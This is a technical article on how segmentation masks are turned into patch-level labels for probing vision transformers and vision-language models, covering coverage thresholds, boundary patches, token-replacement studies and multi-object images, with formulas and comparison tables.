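The choice of rule can determine whether a small object gets any object patches. A square object the size of one patch touches four patches, and under the more-than-half rule it gets no object patch in 39% of positions. A square with less than half the area of a patch never gets one, which is why COCO's small objects have no object patches at an input size of 224 pixels. At least one is guaranteed only once the square has more than twice the area of a patch. Between those sizes, the result depends on the object's position.

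The same reasoning gives the average number of patches above any threshold $t$:

$$N(t) = (a-1)^2 + 4(a-1)(1-t) + 4\,(1 - t + t\ln t)$$

With *PANC*'s thresholds of 0.6 and 0.05, the object three patches wide gets 7.6 object patches. Another 7.2 patches are discarded, and 1.2 that contain only a sliver of the object count as background.

The token counts in *Grounding Isn't Knowing* give a rough check of the formula on real objects. For LLaVA-1.5, the masks of the objects whose position was being asked about touched an average of 28.5 of the 576 tokens (4.94%). A square that touches 28.5 tokens on average is about 4.3 patches wide and has an area of 18.8 patches, so the any-pixel rule would increase its area by about half. When Liu and colleagues shrank these token sets by one token on every side, about 10 tokens remained, close to the 11 or so that the formula predicts.

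The reference objects fit the square approximation less well. Their masks touched 44 tokens on average, and shrinking the masks left about 15, where a square would have kept about 21. Many of these objects were tables and chairs, which have thin legs.

### Thin objects

The more-than-half rule can leave a thin object with no object patches. Suppose one tube of a bicycle frame is 4 pixels thick and 48 pixels long in the encoder's input. An upright tube covers at most 0.25 of any 16-pixel patch, and one that runs from corner to corner of a patch covers only 0.32. An upright bar must be more than 8 pixels thick to cover more than half of a patch. A frame made of such tubes therefore gets object patches at most where several parts meet. If a probe detects the rest of the frame, those correct detections are counted as errors.

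The any-pixel rule keeps the tube but adds a lot of its surroundings. For a convex shape (one without dents or holes) with area $A$, width $W$ and height $H$, all measured in patches, the average number of patches it touches at a random position is

$$A + W + H + 1$$

This holds because the positions at which a patch-sized square overlaps the shape form a region with exactly this area, and the grid has one patch per unit of area. For a square object, the expression reduces to $(a+1)^2$.

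The upright tube is 0.25 wide and 3 high, with an area of 0.75. It touches 5 patches on average, and only 15% of their pixels show the tube. At 45 degrees it touches 6.3 patches on average, and the share falls to 12%.

*PANC* had this problem with photographs of cracks thinner than a patch, so it lowered its thresholds to 0.02 for object patches and 0.001 for background patches. A 256-pixel patch then needs at least six crack pixels to count as an object example and must have none to count as background. A one-pixel-wide crack running straight across the patch covers 0.06 of it, well above the object threshold. The same thresholds would work badly for dogs or cars, because almost every patch that the object touches would count as an object patch.

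COCO's masks partly hide the problem because their outlines have no holes, so a mask drawn around a bicycle wheel includes the gaps between the spokes. Patches on the wheel may then pass the more-than-half rule even though most of their pixels show the street behind it. A finer grid is often better than a different threshold, since a tube that fills a quarter of a patch's width fills half of it when the input image's width and height are doubled.

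### More than half or the largest share

So far a patch could only be object or background. If the label has to name one of several classes, the usual choice is the class with the largest overlap. With $c_k$ as the share of the patch that belongs to class $k$,

$$y = \arg\max_k c_k$$

Suppose a patch is 40% dog, 35% sofa and 25% carpet. The largest-overlap rule labels it dog. The more-than-half rule gives it no label, and code that treats unassigned patches as background would label it background. With only two classes, the rules agree except on ties.

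*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest overlap to study why language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. It adds up the attention that the model pays to the tokens of each class and measures how widely that attention spreads across classes. The more-than-half rule would not work here because it would leave some tokens without a class, and the attention to them would not be counted. A possible drawback of using the largest overlap is that if a patch is 40% dog and two other classes cover 35% and 25%, all of the attention to it counts toward the dog. Dividing the attention in those proportions would also account for all of it.

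Song and colleagues call their method a "majority-overlap rule", although the winning class doesn't need a majority. Singal, whose probes predict whether two patches belong to the same object, assigns patches to ADE20K and COCO objects by "majority vote", which could mean either rule. If the largest share is enough, the patch in the example belongs to the dog and can form a pair with other dog patches. If a majority is required, the patch belongs to no object and forms no pairs. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which rule Singal used, which a formula or a line of code would show.

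The largest-overlap rule also depends on how finely the dataset divides the surroundings. If sofa and carpet both count as "background", that class covers 60% of the patch, so the patch is labeled "background" instead of "dog". The rule therefore tends to label more patches "dog" when the dataset has more classes, even if the dog's mask is the same.

Unlabelled pixels can also change the result of the more-than-half rule. If the annotators never labelled the carpet and the code leaves those pixels out of the denominator, the dog's coverage rises to 40/75, or 53%, and the patch becomes a dog patch.

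Another weakness is that a class can win with a small share of the patch, for example 26% when the patch contains four classes. The label doesn't include this share, so it is worth storing the share with the label and checking whether the probe's errors come mainly from patches where it was low.

### Rules hidden in the resizing function

Many programs have no explicit coverage rule. They shrink the mask to the size of the patch grid with a library function, so the labels depend on which function is used.

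Area averaging gives the exact coverage of each patch, and the next line of code determines which rule turns that coverage into a label. Rounding applies the more-than-half rule. Converting the averages to integers without rounding drops the decimal part, so a coverage of 0.97 becomes 0. This applies the full-coverage rule, probably by accident.

Max pooling keeps the highest value in each patch, which on a mask of zeros and ones is the any-pixel rule. Min pooling keeps the lowest value, which is the full-coverage rule. On a semantic mask, max pooling returns the highest class number in the patch, so the code has to make a separate zero-or-one mask for each class first.

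Nearest-neighbour resizing, with its single pixel per patch, roughly follows the centre-pixel rule:

$$y = m(x_0, y_0)$$

where $m$ is again the zero-or-one mask and $(x_0, y_0)$ is the middle of the patch. The rule is quick to compute and, over many random positions, gives an object the right number of patches on average. For an individual patch it is less reliable, because it ignores all the other pixels. It can miss a patch that is almost entirely dog if the middle pixel falls on the lead. The upright bicycle tube gets a whole column of object patches in a quarter of its positions and none in the rest.

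A patch 16 pixels wide has no middle pixel, and libraries differ in which pixel they use instead. PyTorch's default nearest-neighbour mode takes the pixel in the patch's top left corner. This is equivalent to shifting the mask half a patch right and half a patch down before applying the centre-pixel rule. PyTorch's "nearest-exact" mode takes a pixel next to the true centre.

It can be hard to tell from a paper which function produced the labels. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* describes its masks as "downscaled" to the patch grid and leaves out mixed patches. Nearest-neighbour resizing cannot identify those patches because it gives each patch either 0 or 1. Identifying them requires the coverage itself, or max and min pooling together.

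Patches can also be chosen by their position relative to the object's centre. *ROSE* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains a segmentation model in which single patches predict whole objects. The patch containing an object's centre of mass and the eight patches around it learn to predict that object, whatever its size. This works for *ROSE* because the model needs only a few patches per object and each outputs a complete mask.

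These nine patches would be misleading as labels for a probe. An object one patch in size would fill at most a ninth of their area. If a bus filled the picture, most of the patches on it would not be labelled as object patches. The centre of mass of a ring-shaped object lies in the hole.

### Soft labels

The researcher can also skip the threshold and use the coverage itself as the label. The usual loss for a yes-or-no probe works without changes:

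$$L = -\left[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the probe's output. This is exactly the average loss over the patch's pixels if each pixel keeps its own label and the probe has to give all of them the same prediction. The loss is lowest at $p = c$, so the probe learns to estimate how much of the patch the object fills.

Soft labels suit questions about how much of a patch an object covers. They also preserve thin objects, so the bicycle tube gets a label of 0.25 or less, but not 0. Their main disadvantage is that the probe's output is ambiguous. A prediction of 0.5 may mean that a dog fills half of the patch, or that the probe cannot distinguish a patch full of dog from a patch with none.

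Coverage is also an imperfect measure of how much evidence a patch contains. Two patches may both be 30% dog, one with an eye and the other with a bit of brown fur. The probe could assign a high probability of "dog" to the first, which would be an error under a soft label of 0.3.

With soft labels, even a perfect probe has a loss above zero on partly covered patches (0.69 at a coverage of one half), so its loss can't be compared with the loss from hard labels. Accuracy applies only if the researcher converts labels and predictions back to yes or no, which requires a threshold again. The average difference between predicted and true coverage needs no threshold.

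The same fractions can serve as weights when a researcher wants one vector for a whole object:

$$\bar z = \frac{\sum_i c_i z_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the token of patch $i$. For the square object three patches wide, a plain average over all 16 patches that it touches draws on pixels of which 56% show the object. Weighting by coverage raises this to 79%, without discarding any patch.

*Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* uses both approaches. It builds its object vectors from a weighted average of this kind. A second part of the training makes patches of the same object similar to each other and different from all other patches. For this part, it assigns a patch to an object only if the object's mask covers more than half of the patch. The remaining patches are background, so the training pushes a horse's patches away from a patch that is 45% horse.

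A 17-by-17-pixel object exceeds the paper's minimum size of 256 pixels and therefore counts as present. If it lies across the corner where four patches meet, it covers less than a third of each, so it has an object vector but no assigned patches.

### Matching the rule to the question

The table lists the rules that papers from 2026 state, along with what they use the labels for.

| Work | Coverage rule | Use of the labels |
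|---|---|---|
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Any pixel | Removing an object's tokens |
| Liu and colleagues | Any pixel | Removing an object's tokens |
| *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* | Any pixel | Shutting out patches without paint |
| *The Explainability Illusion* | More than half | Comparing class scores on object and background |
| *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* | More than half | Counting selected patches on a bird |
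| *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* | More than half, with coverage as weight in averages | Training an encoder |
| Singal | "Majority vote" | Testing whether two patches share an object |
| Song and colleagues | Largest overlap | Adding up attention by class |
| *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* | Full or zero coverage, the rest ignored | Training and scoring a probe |
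| *PANC* | At least 0.6 for object, at most 0.05 for background, the rest discarded | Choosing example tokens |

A probe that tests whether an object is under a patch can use the more-than-half rule if every patch needs a score. Keeping only patches with full or zero coverage gives cleaner labels, but the result then applies only to patches without a boundary. For a probe that tests which class is under a patch, the largest overlap is the natural rule because it always assigns a class.

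To show that background tokens carry information about the image's class, a researcher needs background patches that contain none of the object, which means patches with zero coverage. Under the more-than-half rule, 18% of the square object three patches wide lies in patches labeled as background, and a probe could predict the class from those pixels. Requiring zero coverage still leaves 180 of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid as background.

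## Patches on the object's boundary

Under the more-than-half rule, a patch that is 49% dog and one that is 51% dog get opposite labels, although they look almost the same. Most mask errors also fall in such boundary patches, whose coverage is between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, drawing the outline 3 pixels out of place changed the coverage of the patches along it by 0.07 on the coarser grid and 0.17 on the finer one, while patches away from the edge kept their labels. Over many objects, the coverages of patches along the outline are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the same error changes the labels of about 7% of them on the coarser grid and about 17% on the finer one.

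Masks are less accurate around fine details. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) shows a prediction from DINO features that follows the outline of a toy dragon, including its tail and horns, more closely than the dataset's own mask does. A probe scored against such a mask loses points for labeling the tail correctly.

Most of the patches that a small object touches are boundary patches. A square object $a$ patches wide touches $(a+1)^2$ patches, and $4a$ of them are boundary patches. The boundary share is 100% for an object one patch wide, 75% for one three patches wide, and 33% for one ten patches wide.

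A patch can also cross a boundary between parts of the same object. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) measured 26,459 patches on objects with annotated parts and found that 21.9% contained more than one part. The measure ignores background pixels, so a patch that is half beak and half sky counts as having one part. Anyone who labels patches by part also has to decide what to do with patches that contain several.

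### Keeping, ignoring, shrinking and widening

The simplest option is to keep boundary patches and label them by the coverage rule. Singal does this, and the probe did best on the smallest objects, recognising 97.5% of same-object patch pairs when the object had 2 to 4 patches but only 61.6% when it had 64 or more. A square object two patches wide gets about 3.6 object patches under the more-than-half rule, and only one of them is fully covered, so boundary patches evidently didn't stop the probe from grouping patches correctly. However, patches of a small object are close together, which makes the probe more likely to link them. These percentages also cover only pairs from the same object, so they don't measure how often the probe linked a boundary patch to a patch on the other side of the outline.

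A more cautious researcher ignores patches whose coverage falls within a band, for example between 0.1 and 0.9. Shrinking and widening work on the patch grid instead. To shrink a mask by one patch, the code takes all the patches that the mask touches and removes those that border a patch outside the set. To widen it, the code adds every neighbouring patch, including diagonal ones. The table shows average results for a square object three patches wide, well inside the image.

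| Treatment | Object patches | Object patches without any object pixels | Ignored patches | Background patches with some object pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Ignore coverage from 0.1 to 0.9 | 4.8 | 0 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Shrink by one, label the rest background | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Shrink by one, ignore the removed patches | 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Widen by one | 36 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
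| Widen by two | 64 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking makes sense only if the researcher also ignores the twelve patches it removes, since all of them contain pieces of the object.

Ignoring the band also biases the data toward large objects. It removes 44% of the patches that the more-than-half rule labels as object patches for this object, but only 15% for an object ten patches wide. A probe's score on the remaining patches is therefore a poor measure of how well it does on small objects.

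*PANC*, which ignores patches with coverage between 0.05 and 0.6, includes an experiment that bears on whether the cleaner training data is worth it. The method uses labelled example tokens to steer the segmentation of a new image, and the experiment flipped some of those labels at random. With 10% flipped, the average overlap with the correct mask was unchanged at 66.5% on everyday photographs and 91.0% on cracks. With 20% flipped, it fell by 2.7 points on both, and with half flipped it collapsed. The test used only six images per dataset, and random flips are a mild kind of error because they don't consistently favour one label. If masks are consistently too wide, every error pushes the probe towards labelling the surroundings as "object". A few random errors at the boundary therefore probably do little harm in training, but a systematic error may do a lot.

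Seong, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Proxy Anchor Propagation for Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation*, also leave out doubtful patches. Their training pulls similar patches together and pushes different ones apart, but it doesn't push away patches of intermediate similarity. They measure similarity with the encoder's features because they have no masks. That works for training a segmentation model, but it would be a bad way to choose which patches to ignore when scoring a probe. It would discard the patches that the encoder represents ambiguously, and that alone would raise the score.

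Widening, like the any-pixel rule, suits experiments that remove an object. *SpurLens* (2025), a method for finding misleading visual cues that language models rely on, widens masks as a side effect. Qwen2-VL, one of the models it tests, merges patches 14 pixels wide into tokens that cover 28 by 28 pixels, and the SpurLens code drops all four patches of a token if the mask touches any of them. For a square object 56 pixels wide, the dropped area is on average 2.25 times the object's area. Dropping patches individually would reduce this to 1.56 times.

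For probe labels, a widened mask is useful mainly for choosing background patches that are clearly away from the object. If every patch inside the widened mask were labeled "object", the square in the table would get 20 object patches that show no part of the square.

The remaining option is to keep boundary patches but score them as a third group. Overall accuracy can hide low accuracy on these patches. For the square object in a 14 by 14 grid, with 12 boundary patches, a probe that is right on 95% of clean patches and 65% of boundary patches still has an overall accuracy of 93%.

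*A Controlled Benchmark of Visual State-Space Backbones with Domain-Shift and Boundary Analysis* (2026) does this for single pixels in aerial images. It scores predictions by their overlap with the correct regions, averaged over classes. Two of the strongest models scored 58 to 59 in the interior of regions and 28 to 29 within a few pixels of an outline. The paper attributes the gap to the models' difficulty with thin roads and building outlines. Annotation errors may also contribute, since annotations are least reliable along outlines.

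A probe can also learn boundary patches as a separate class. *From Edges to Depth* uses BSDS500, a dataset of hand-drawn contours, and labels a patch 1 if it overlaps a contour that several annotators agreed on, and 0 otherwise. These labels don't record which side of the contour belongs to an object. Including that information requires three labels: object, boundary and background.

### Replacing an object's tokens

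These options all concern what a patch shows. Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who showed that a language model needs an object's tokens to name it, also tested different parts of the object. After the vision encoder had processed the whole photograph, they replaced tokens with the average token over ImageNet's validation images. In further runs, they shrank or widened the set chosen by the any-pixel rule by one or two tokens. The model then had to list the objects in the picture from COCO's categories, and an answer counted as correct if it included the object in question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The token shares are for the two LLaVA models, which use the same grid.

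| Replaced tokens | Share of all tokens | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Object, shrunk by two | 1% | 57.8 | 65.2 | 83.4 |
| Object, shrunk by one | 3% | 55.3 | 65.5 | 81.9 |
| Object | 8% | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 |
| Object, widened by one | 14% | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 |
| Object, widened by two | 21% | 10.6 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| Random | 8% | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.1 |

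Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the essential information lies within the object's boundaries. The random control partly supports this, since it lowered the 7B model's score by only 1.5 points. An appendix reports similar results for the same comparison on PASCAL VOC.

The results for shrunken masks are harder to interpret. An average object touches about 46 of LLaVA's 576 tokens. Shrinking the mask limits replacement to a core of about 17 tokens and leaves a ring of about 29 intact. Replacing the core lowered the 7B model's score by 2.8 points and had no visible effect on the 13B model. Taken at face value, this means that the core is dispensable as long as the ring is there, not that the essential information is inside.

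But the core is also the smaller set. The model may get the object's name mostly from the ring, it may be able to get the name from either part and fail only when both are missing, or it may need a certain number of object tokens, wherever they are. Each of these would produce a small drop for the core and a large one for the whole object.

Some objects may have no core. If a vertical or horizontal object is no more than one token thick (about 27 pixels in a photograph 640 pixels wide), it touches at most two rows or columns of tokens, and shrinking removes both. No tokens are then replaced, so the model's answer to the unaltered image counts as evidence that shrunken masks do little harm. Schaumlöffel and colleagues include objects as small as 0.4% of the image area, so there could be many such cases, but they report only the average share of replaced tokens.

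Token count can't be the whole explanation, though. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also ranked tokens by integrated gradients, a method that estimates how strongly each input affects the answer. Replacing the top 1% lowered the 7B model's score by 5.4 points, nearly twice the drop from replacing the 3% in the core. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the integrated-gradients test replaces tokens in every image, including those where the core is empty.

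The results for the widened masks fit the paper's interpretation less well. The ring of tokens just outside the object contains no object pixels according to the mask, but replacing it along with the object's tokens lowered the score by another 8.2 points in the 7B model, 16.3 in the 13B model and 9.5 in InternVL. Doubling the share of random tokens from 8% to 16% changed the score by 0.2 points or less in all three. So tokens next to the object help the model name it, at least when the object's own tokens are gone. The encoder may have copied information about the object into them, they may show surroundings that suggest the object (a plate under a pizza), or the mask may be a little too tight. Replacing a second ring lowered the score by at most 3 more points, although by then it had little room left to fall.

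The ring of patches outside the mask matters for locating the object. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues filled it with randomly chosen copies of the object's own tokens and asked for a bounding box, the box grew to match. Shuffling the tokens within the object left the boxes from LLaVA's 7B model as accurate as before, so LLaVA apparently needs object tokens at the edge, but not the original ones. In InternVL, however, the same shuffling cut box accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%.

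### Two related studies

The method goes back to Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They used small objects, 12.6 tokens on average, in images with few other objects and none of the same kind. They kept only images where LLaVA-1.5 recognised the object but failed to when noise covered it. Then they replaced the object's tokens, with or without a "buffer" of one or two tokens around them, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

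| Replaced tokens | Average number | Describing the image | Asking whether the object is there | Questions such as "What is on the bed?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and one buffer | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two buffers | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

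Neo and colleagues summarize this as a drop of over 70% when the model loses the object's tokens, but the drop is that large only when the buffer tokens around the object are removed too. In image descriptions, removing the object's own tokens alone causes less than half of that drop.

In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, replacing the object's own tokens caused most of the damage. Object size may explain the difference, since a single buffer around a small object more than doubles the number of replaced tokens. The choice of tokens may matter too. Neo and colleagues took the patches that "originally contained that object" and don't say how much of a patch the object had to cover. If their rule was stricter than any-pixel, their first buffer also removed pieces of the object.

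They also tried leaving the tokens in place and blocking attention to them from the position that produces the answer. Performance fell to 82% of normal when they blocked only the object tokens, 67% when they also blocked a one-token border around the object, and 68% with a two-token border. Here too, the useful information seems to extend about one token beyond the object.

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the replacement test, this time asking the model to choose which of four descriptions, such as "left of" or "behind", matched how two objects were arranged. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 24.8% with all its tokens, no better than guessing, so its results can't be used to assess the boundary. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 96.1%. Replacing the tokens of the object whose position was in question lowered its score to 94.8%. Widening that set by one token lowered it to 89.7%, while replacing the same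 number of random tokens lowered it only to 94.5%.

Liu and colleagues think the model relies more on the rough layout around the objects than on their exact outlines. The widened set might have included patches from the second object, since the two often stood side by side, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason, because Qwen's accuracy at locating the second object fell by only 2 points.

Qwen's bounding boxes changed much more. Replacing the core, which made up 53% of the object's tokens on average, barely changed their accuracy (84.6%, against 84.5% before), but replacing all of the object's tokens reduced it to 19.6%. Liu and colleagues write that precise localization depends on evidence inside the object, but these results suggest that the evidence is in the ring. An empty core is a less likely explanation here than in the COCO experiment, because the shrunken masks still contained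 so many tokens.

### Replacing only the ring

Schaumlöffel and colleagues, Neo and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all use nested sets of patches, in which the larger set always includes the smaller one. None of them report the effect of removing only the boundary ring and keeping the core. The appendix to Schaumlöffel and colleagues' paper has no such test either.

That comparison would be easy to run. For example, an object that touches 6 by 6 tokens has a ring of 20 tokens and a core of 16. One run would replace the 16 core tokens, another 16 tokens drawn at random from the ring, and a third 16 tokens elsewhere in the image. All three runs would have to exclude objects with no core or a core of one or two tokens. If replacing the ring tokens did more damage than replacing the core, location would matter and the ring would be more important. If the damage were equal, the number of tokens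 would be the more likely explanation.

However, equal numbers of tokens don't contain equal amounts of the object. For a square five patches wide, the 20 ring patches have an average coverage of 45%, so 16 of them hold about as much of the object as 7 core patches. A larger drop for the core could mean only that more of the object was gone. A run that replaces 7 core tokens would be worth adding.

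Even then, two small drops would not show whether the core and the ring can substitute for each other. The researcher can test this by doing the reverse, keeping 16 tokens from one part and replacing the rest of the object. If the model still classifies the object correctly with only the 16 core tokens and with only the 16 ring tokens, either part is enough.

### What follows for a probe's labels

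The small drops for shrunken masks are no reason to doubt that core patches are good object patches. Replacing tokens shows what a language model loses when a whole group of them disappears, whereas a probe reads one token at a time. If every token in both the core and the ring of a dog encodes "dog", replacing the core does no harm because the model still has the ring, but a probe would find the class in every core token.

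The large drops for widened masks also do not justify labelling the neighbouring patches "object", because doing so would hide any spread of object information into the outer ring.

To test whether object information has spread through the background, it is safer to score the patches next to the object separately and take the main background sample from at least two patches away. For the square object three patches wide, widening the mask by one patch leaves 160 of 196 patches as background.

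The distance of one token may not suit other encoders. In LLaVA-1.5 a token spans 1/24 of the padded image's width, but in a 14 by 14 grid a patch spans 1/14. The three studies also replaced tokens after the encoder had mixed them, so their results are a poor guide to tokens from an early layer. *SpurLens* removes the patches before the encoder's attention layers mix them, so the object's pixels can't influence any other token. Comparing the two kinds of removal on the same masks would help show how much of the outer ring's value comes from the object and how much from the ring's own surroundings.

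## Images with several objects

Suppose a picture shows a person and two dogs on a lawn, divided into a 14 by 14 grid. The person fills 30 of the 196 patches, the larger dog 16, the smaller dog 9, and grass the other 141. A researcher could label one target object against everything else, give each patch one class, give each patch every class it contains, or assign each patch to one individual object. The table applies these four schemes to six kinds of patch. It uses the more-than-half rule for the target object, the largest overlap for single classes and individual objects, and the any-pixel rule for multiple classes.

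| The patch shows | Larger dog against the rest | One class | Several classes | One instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the larger dog | 1 | dog | dog | dog 1 |
| Only the smaller dog | 0 | dog | dog | dog 2 |
| Only the person | 0 | person | person | person 1 |
| 60% larger dog, 40% person | 1 | dog | dog, person | dog 1 |
| 30% of each dog, 40% person | 0 | dog | dog, person | person 1 |
| Only grass | 0 | grass | grass | none |

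In the fifth row, the person's leg is between the two dogs. The dogs together fill 60% of the patch, so the class is "dog", but the person fills more of it than either dog alone.

### What a probe learns from each version

When the larger dog is the target, the labels contradict each other, because the larger dog's tokens are positive and the smaller dog's are negative. If a probe trained on many such pictures can't distinguish the two dogs, its best output for any dog token is 16/25, or 0.64, so it classifies both dogs as positive and gets 9 patches wrong. If the smaller dog is the target, the best output is 0.36, so the probe classifies both dogs as negative and again gets 9 patches wrong. Accuracy is 95.4% in both cases, although the first probe labels every dog patch positive and the second labels none positive. A probe that does distinguish the dogs may be using whatever usually separates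 targets from other dogs, such as size or a position near the middle of the picture.

Giving each patch one class removes the contradiction, but then there is no reason to separate the dogs. Sometimes that is what the researcher wants. Song and colleagues measure how widely a language model's attention spreads over an image, and they pool all objects of a class because attention divided between two dogs doesn't indicate uncertainty about what the image shows.

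When a patch can have several classes, the probe has a separate yes-or-no output for each class. The patch that is 60% dog and 40% person then no longer trains the probe to predict that no person is there.

A classifier with fixed outputs can't learn instance labels because the numbering is arbitrary, and "dog 1" in one picture is a different animal from "dog 1" in the next. One probe in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* instead has ten outputs that have no fixed labels. For each image, the Hungarian matching algorithm pairs these outputs with the objects in whichever way gives the lowest loss. The paper's main probe compares pairs of patches, so it doesn't need to name the objects.

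### False negatives and copied labels

Labeling the person's 30 patches as background is correct for a probe that detects dogs but wrong for one that detects objects of any kind.

The second dog's patches are wrongly labeled negative in either case. They also distort a test of whether background tokens contain the image's class, since 9 of the 180 "background" patches show a dog. If a probe finds the class in 72% of object tokens and 20% of the others, as in the earlier example, the measured background rate would be 22.6% instead of 20%. Merging the masks of all dogs before applying the coverage rule fixes this. A patch covered 30% by one dog and 30% by another is 60% dog, but it fails the more-than-half rule if the code tests each mask separately.

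Merging can't recover a dog that the annotators missed. Missing annotations also affect labels for whole images. To test for hallucinations, Song and colleagues have a language model describe COCO photographs, and they treat a mentioned object as real only if COCO's annotations include it. If the model correctly mentions a dog that the annotators missed, they therefore count the dog as a hallucination.

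Copying an image's label to every patch causes the opposite error. Labeling all 196 tokens "dog" mislabels the 171 that come from patches without a dog. The training loss then pushes the probe's output for each kind of token towards the share of such tokens that come from dog pictures. If 30% of the person patches in the training data come from pictures with a dog, the probe learns to output 0.3 for "dog" on a person patch, rather than 0.

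### When one class predicts another

Such a probe can appear to show that one object's tokens carry information about another object. For example, a researcher might have 1,000 photographs, half of them with a person. Dogs appear in 150 of the 500 with a person and in 50 of the 500 without. The researcher takes one patch without a dog from each photograph, choosing a person patch if there is a person and a grass patch if not. The probe then predicts from that patch's token whether the photograph contains a dog.

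Suppose each token contains only the class of its own patch. The best probe then outputs 0.3 on person patches and 0.1 on grass patches. Its average output is 0.25 for photographs with a dog and 0.19 for photographs without one. That gap looks like dog information that has spread into other tokens, even though no token received any information from a dog patch.

Comparing person patches only with other person patches removes the gap, because the output is 0.3 whether or not there is a dog. The researcher can also resample the photographs until dogs are equally common with and without people. Neither method removes finer clues. For example, a hand holding a lead predicts a dog better than a hand holding a cup, and both are person patches. If a gap remains after matching, the researcher can blank out the dog's pixels before encoding and check whether the gap shrinks, much as Vilas and colleagues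 did when they deleted object tokens from the input.

When a patch can have several class labels, classes can co-occur within a single patch as well as within an image. If a rider sits on a horse, for example, the patches along the border between them are labelled both "person" and "horse". A probe can then correctly predict "person" on some of these patches by recognising the horse's back and the saddle.

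### Occlusion and parts

If one of the dogs stands in front of the person's legs, an accurate person mask excludes the dog and may split into two pieces, with the upper body above the dog and the feet below. Patches on both pieces are person patches, so two patches from different pieces still belong to the same object. Such pairs are worth scoring separately because a probe that only groups neighbouring patches with similar colours would fail on them.

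Singh and colleagues found that some COCO masks include objects in front of the labeled one. A patch might then have a coverage of 0.7 for the dog and 1.0 for the person, and the largest-overlap rule would label it "person" even though most of it shows the dog. A total coverage above 1 indicates an error, because accurate masks of separate objects don't overlap. If the annotation records which object is in front, the pixels in both masks belong to that object. Otherwise, it is safer to ignore the patch.

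Masks of parts overlap with masks of wholes by design. Patches on a car's wheel and door show the same object if whole cars count as objects, but different objects if their parts do. Either choice is reasonable, but a dataset that outlines wheels on some cars and only whole cars elsewhere will give a pair probe contradictory labels. Where the annotation links parts to wholes, as ADE20K's does, the code can assign each part to its whole before computing coverage. If something a person wears or carries has its own class, such as "backpack", its pixels shouldn't also count as part of the person.

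### Leaving out patches or images

The simplest way to handle other objects is to ignore their patches. In the example, that leaves 16 patches of the larger dog and 141 of grass. This makes the labels clean but the task much easier. A probe that has learned to detect "anything that isn't grass" classifies every remaining patch correctly. It would also classify the person's patches as positive, but the score wouldn't reveal this error because it excludes those patches. Ignoring the other objects during training is fine as long as the researcher separately reports how often the probe classifies their patches as positive.

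A stricter remedy is to use only images with a single object, but this discards a lot of data. COCO's validation images have more than seven annotated objects each on average. The remaining images also tend to show one large object in the middle, so size and position become better clues to the label. Testing a probe only on these images also doesn't measure whether it can separate two objects.

Selecting images by annotation count also concentrates annotation errors in the selected images. Suppose a collection has 100 images with one object and 150 with two, and annotators miss each object with a probability of 10%. Then 90 of the one-object images have one annotation, and so do 27 of the two-object images, because annotators missed exactly one of the two objects. So 23% of the selected "single-object" images contain a second, unmarked object, although annotators miss only 10% of objects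 overall.

The third option is to take negatives only from patches with a named class, such as person, grass or sofa. An unlabelled region then never counts as "not dog". The researcher can also report the error rate for each negative class, which is more informative than one overall rate. A probe that predicts "dog" on 2% of grass patches and 40% of cat patches has learned something closer to "furry animal". However, named negatives are not a random sample of the surroundings, so these rates don't describe unannotated parts of the image.

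### Several classes per patch in COCO

Covert, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, turned COCO's segmentation masks into a test with several classes per patch. The label of a patch is the union of the classes in it:

$$y_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if patch } i \text{ contains class } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper states no minimum coverage, so a single pixel of a class is apparently enough to give a patch that label. The 183 classes include countable things (dogs, cups), materials and surfaces (grass, sky), and one class for unlabelled pixels. Because "unlabelled" is a class, the probe also has to predict which patches contain pixels that annotators left unlabelled.

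The probe trains on 118,000 images with a frozen encoder and a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. Covert and colleagues call this task local probing. In a companion task, global probing, the probe predicts all the classes in the image. On a coarser grid each patch contains more classes, and if a single patch covered the whole image, the two tasks would be identical. Covert and colleagues caution that differences in resolution and patch size make some of their models hard to compare.

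They score the probe by computing recall for each class, which is the share of its true labels that the probe finds, and averaging over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Ordinary accuracy was too high to show differences between encoders. For example, if a patch contains 1.5 of the 183 classes on average, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 99.2% of the time.

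False alarms don't lower recall. In the picture with the two dogs, a probe that answers "dog" on all 25 dog patches and all 30 person patches has perfect recall for dogs, although fewer than half of its "dog" answers are correct. The training loss discourages such answers, but testing whether dog information has spread to other patches still requires the false alarm rate too.

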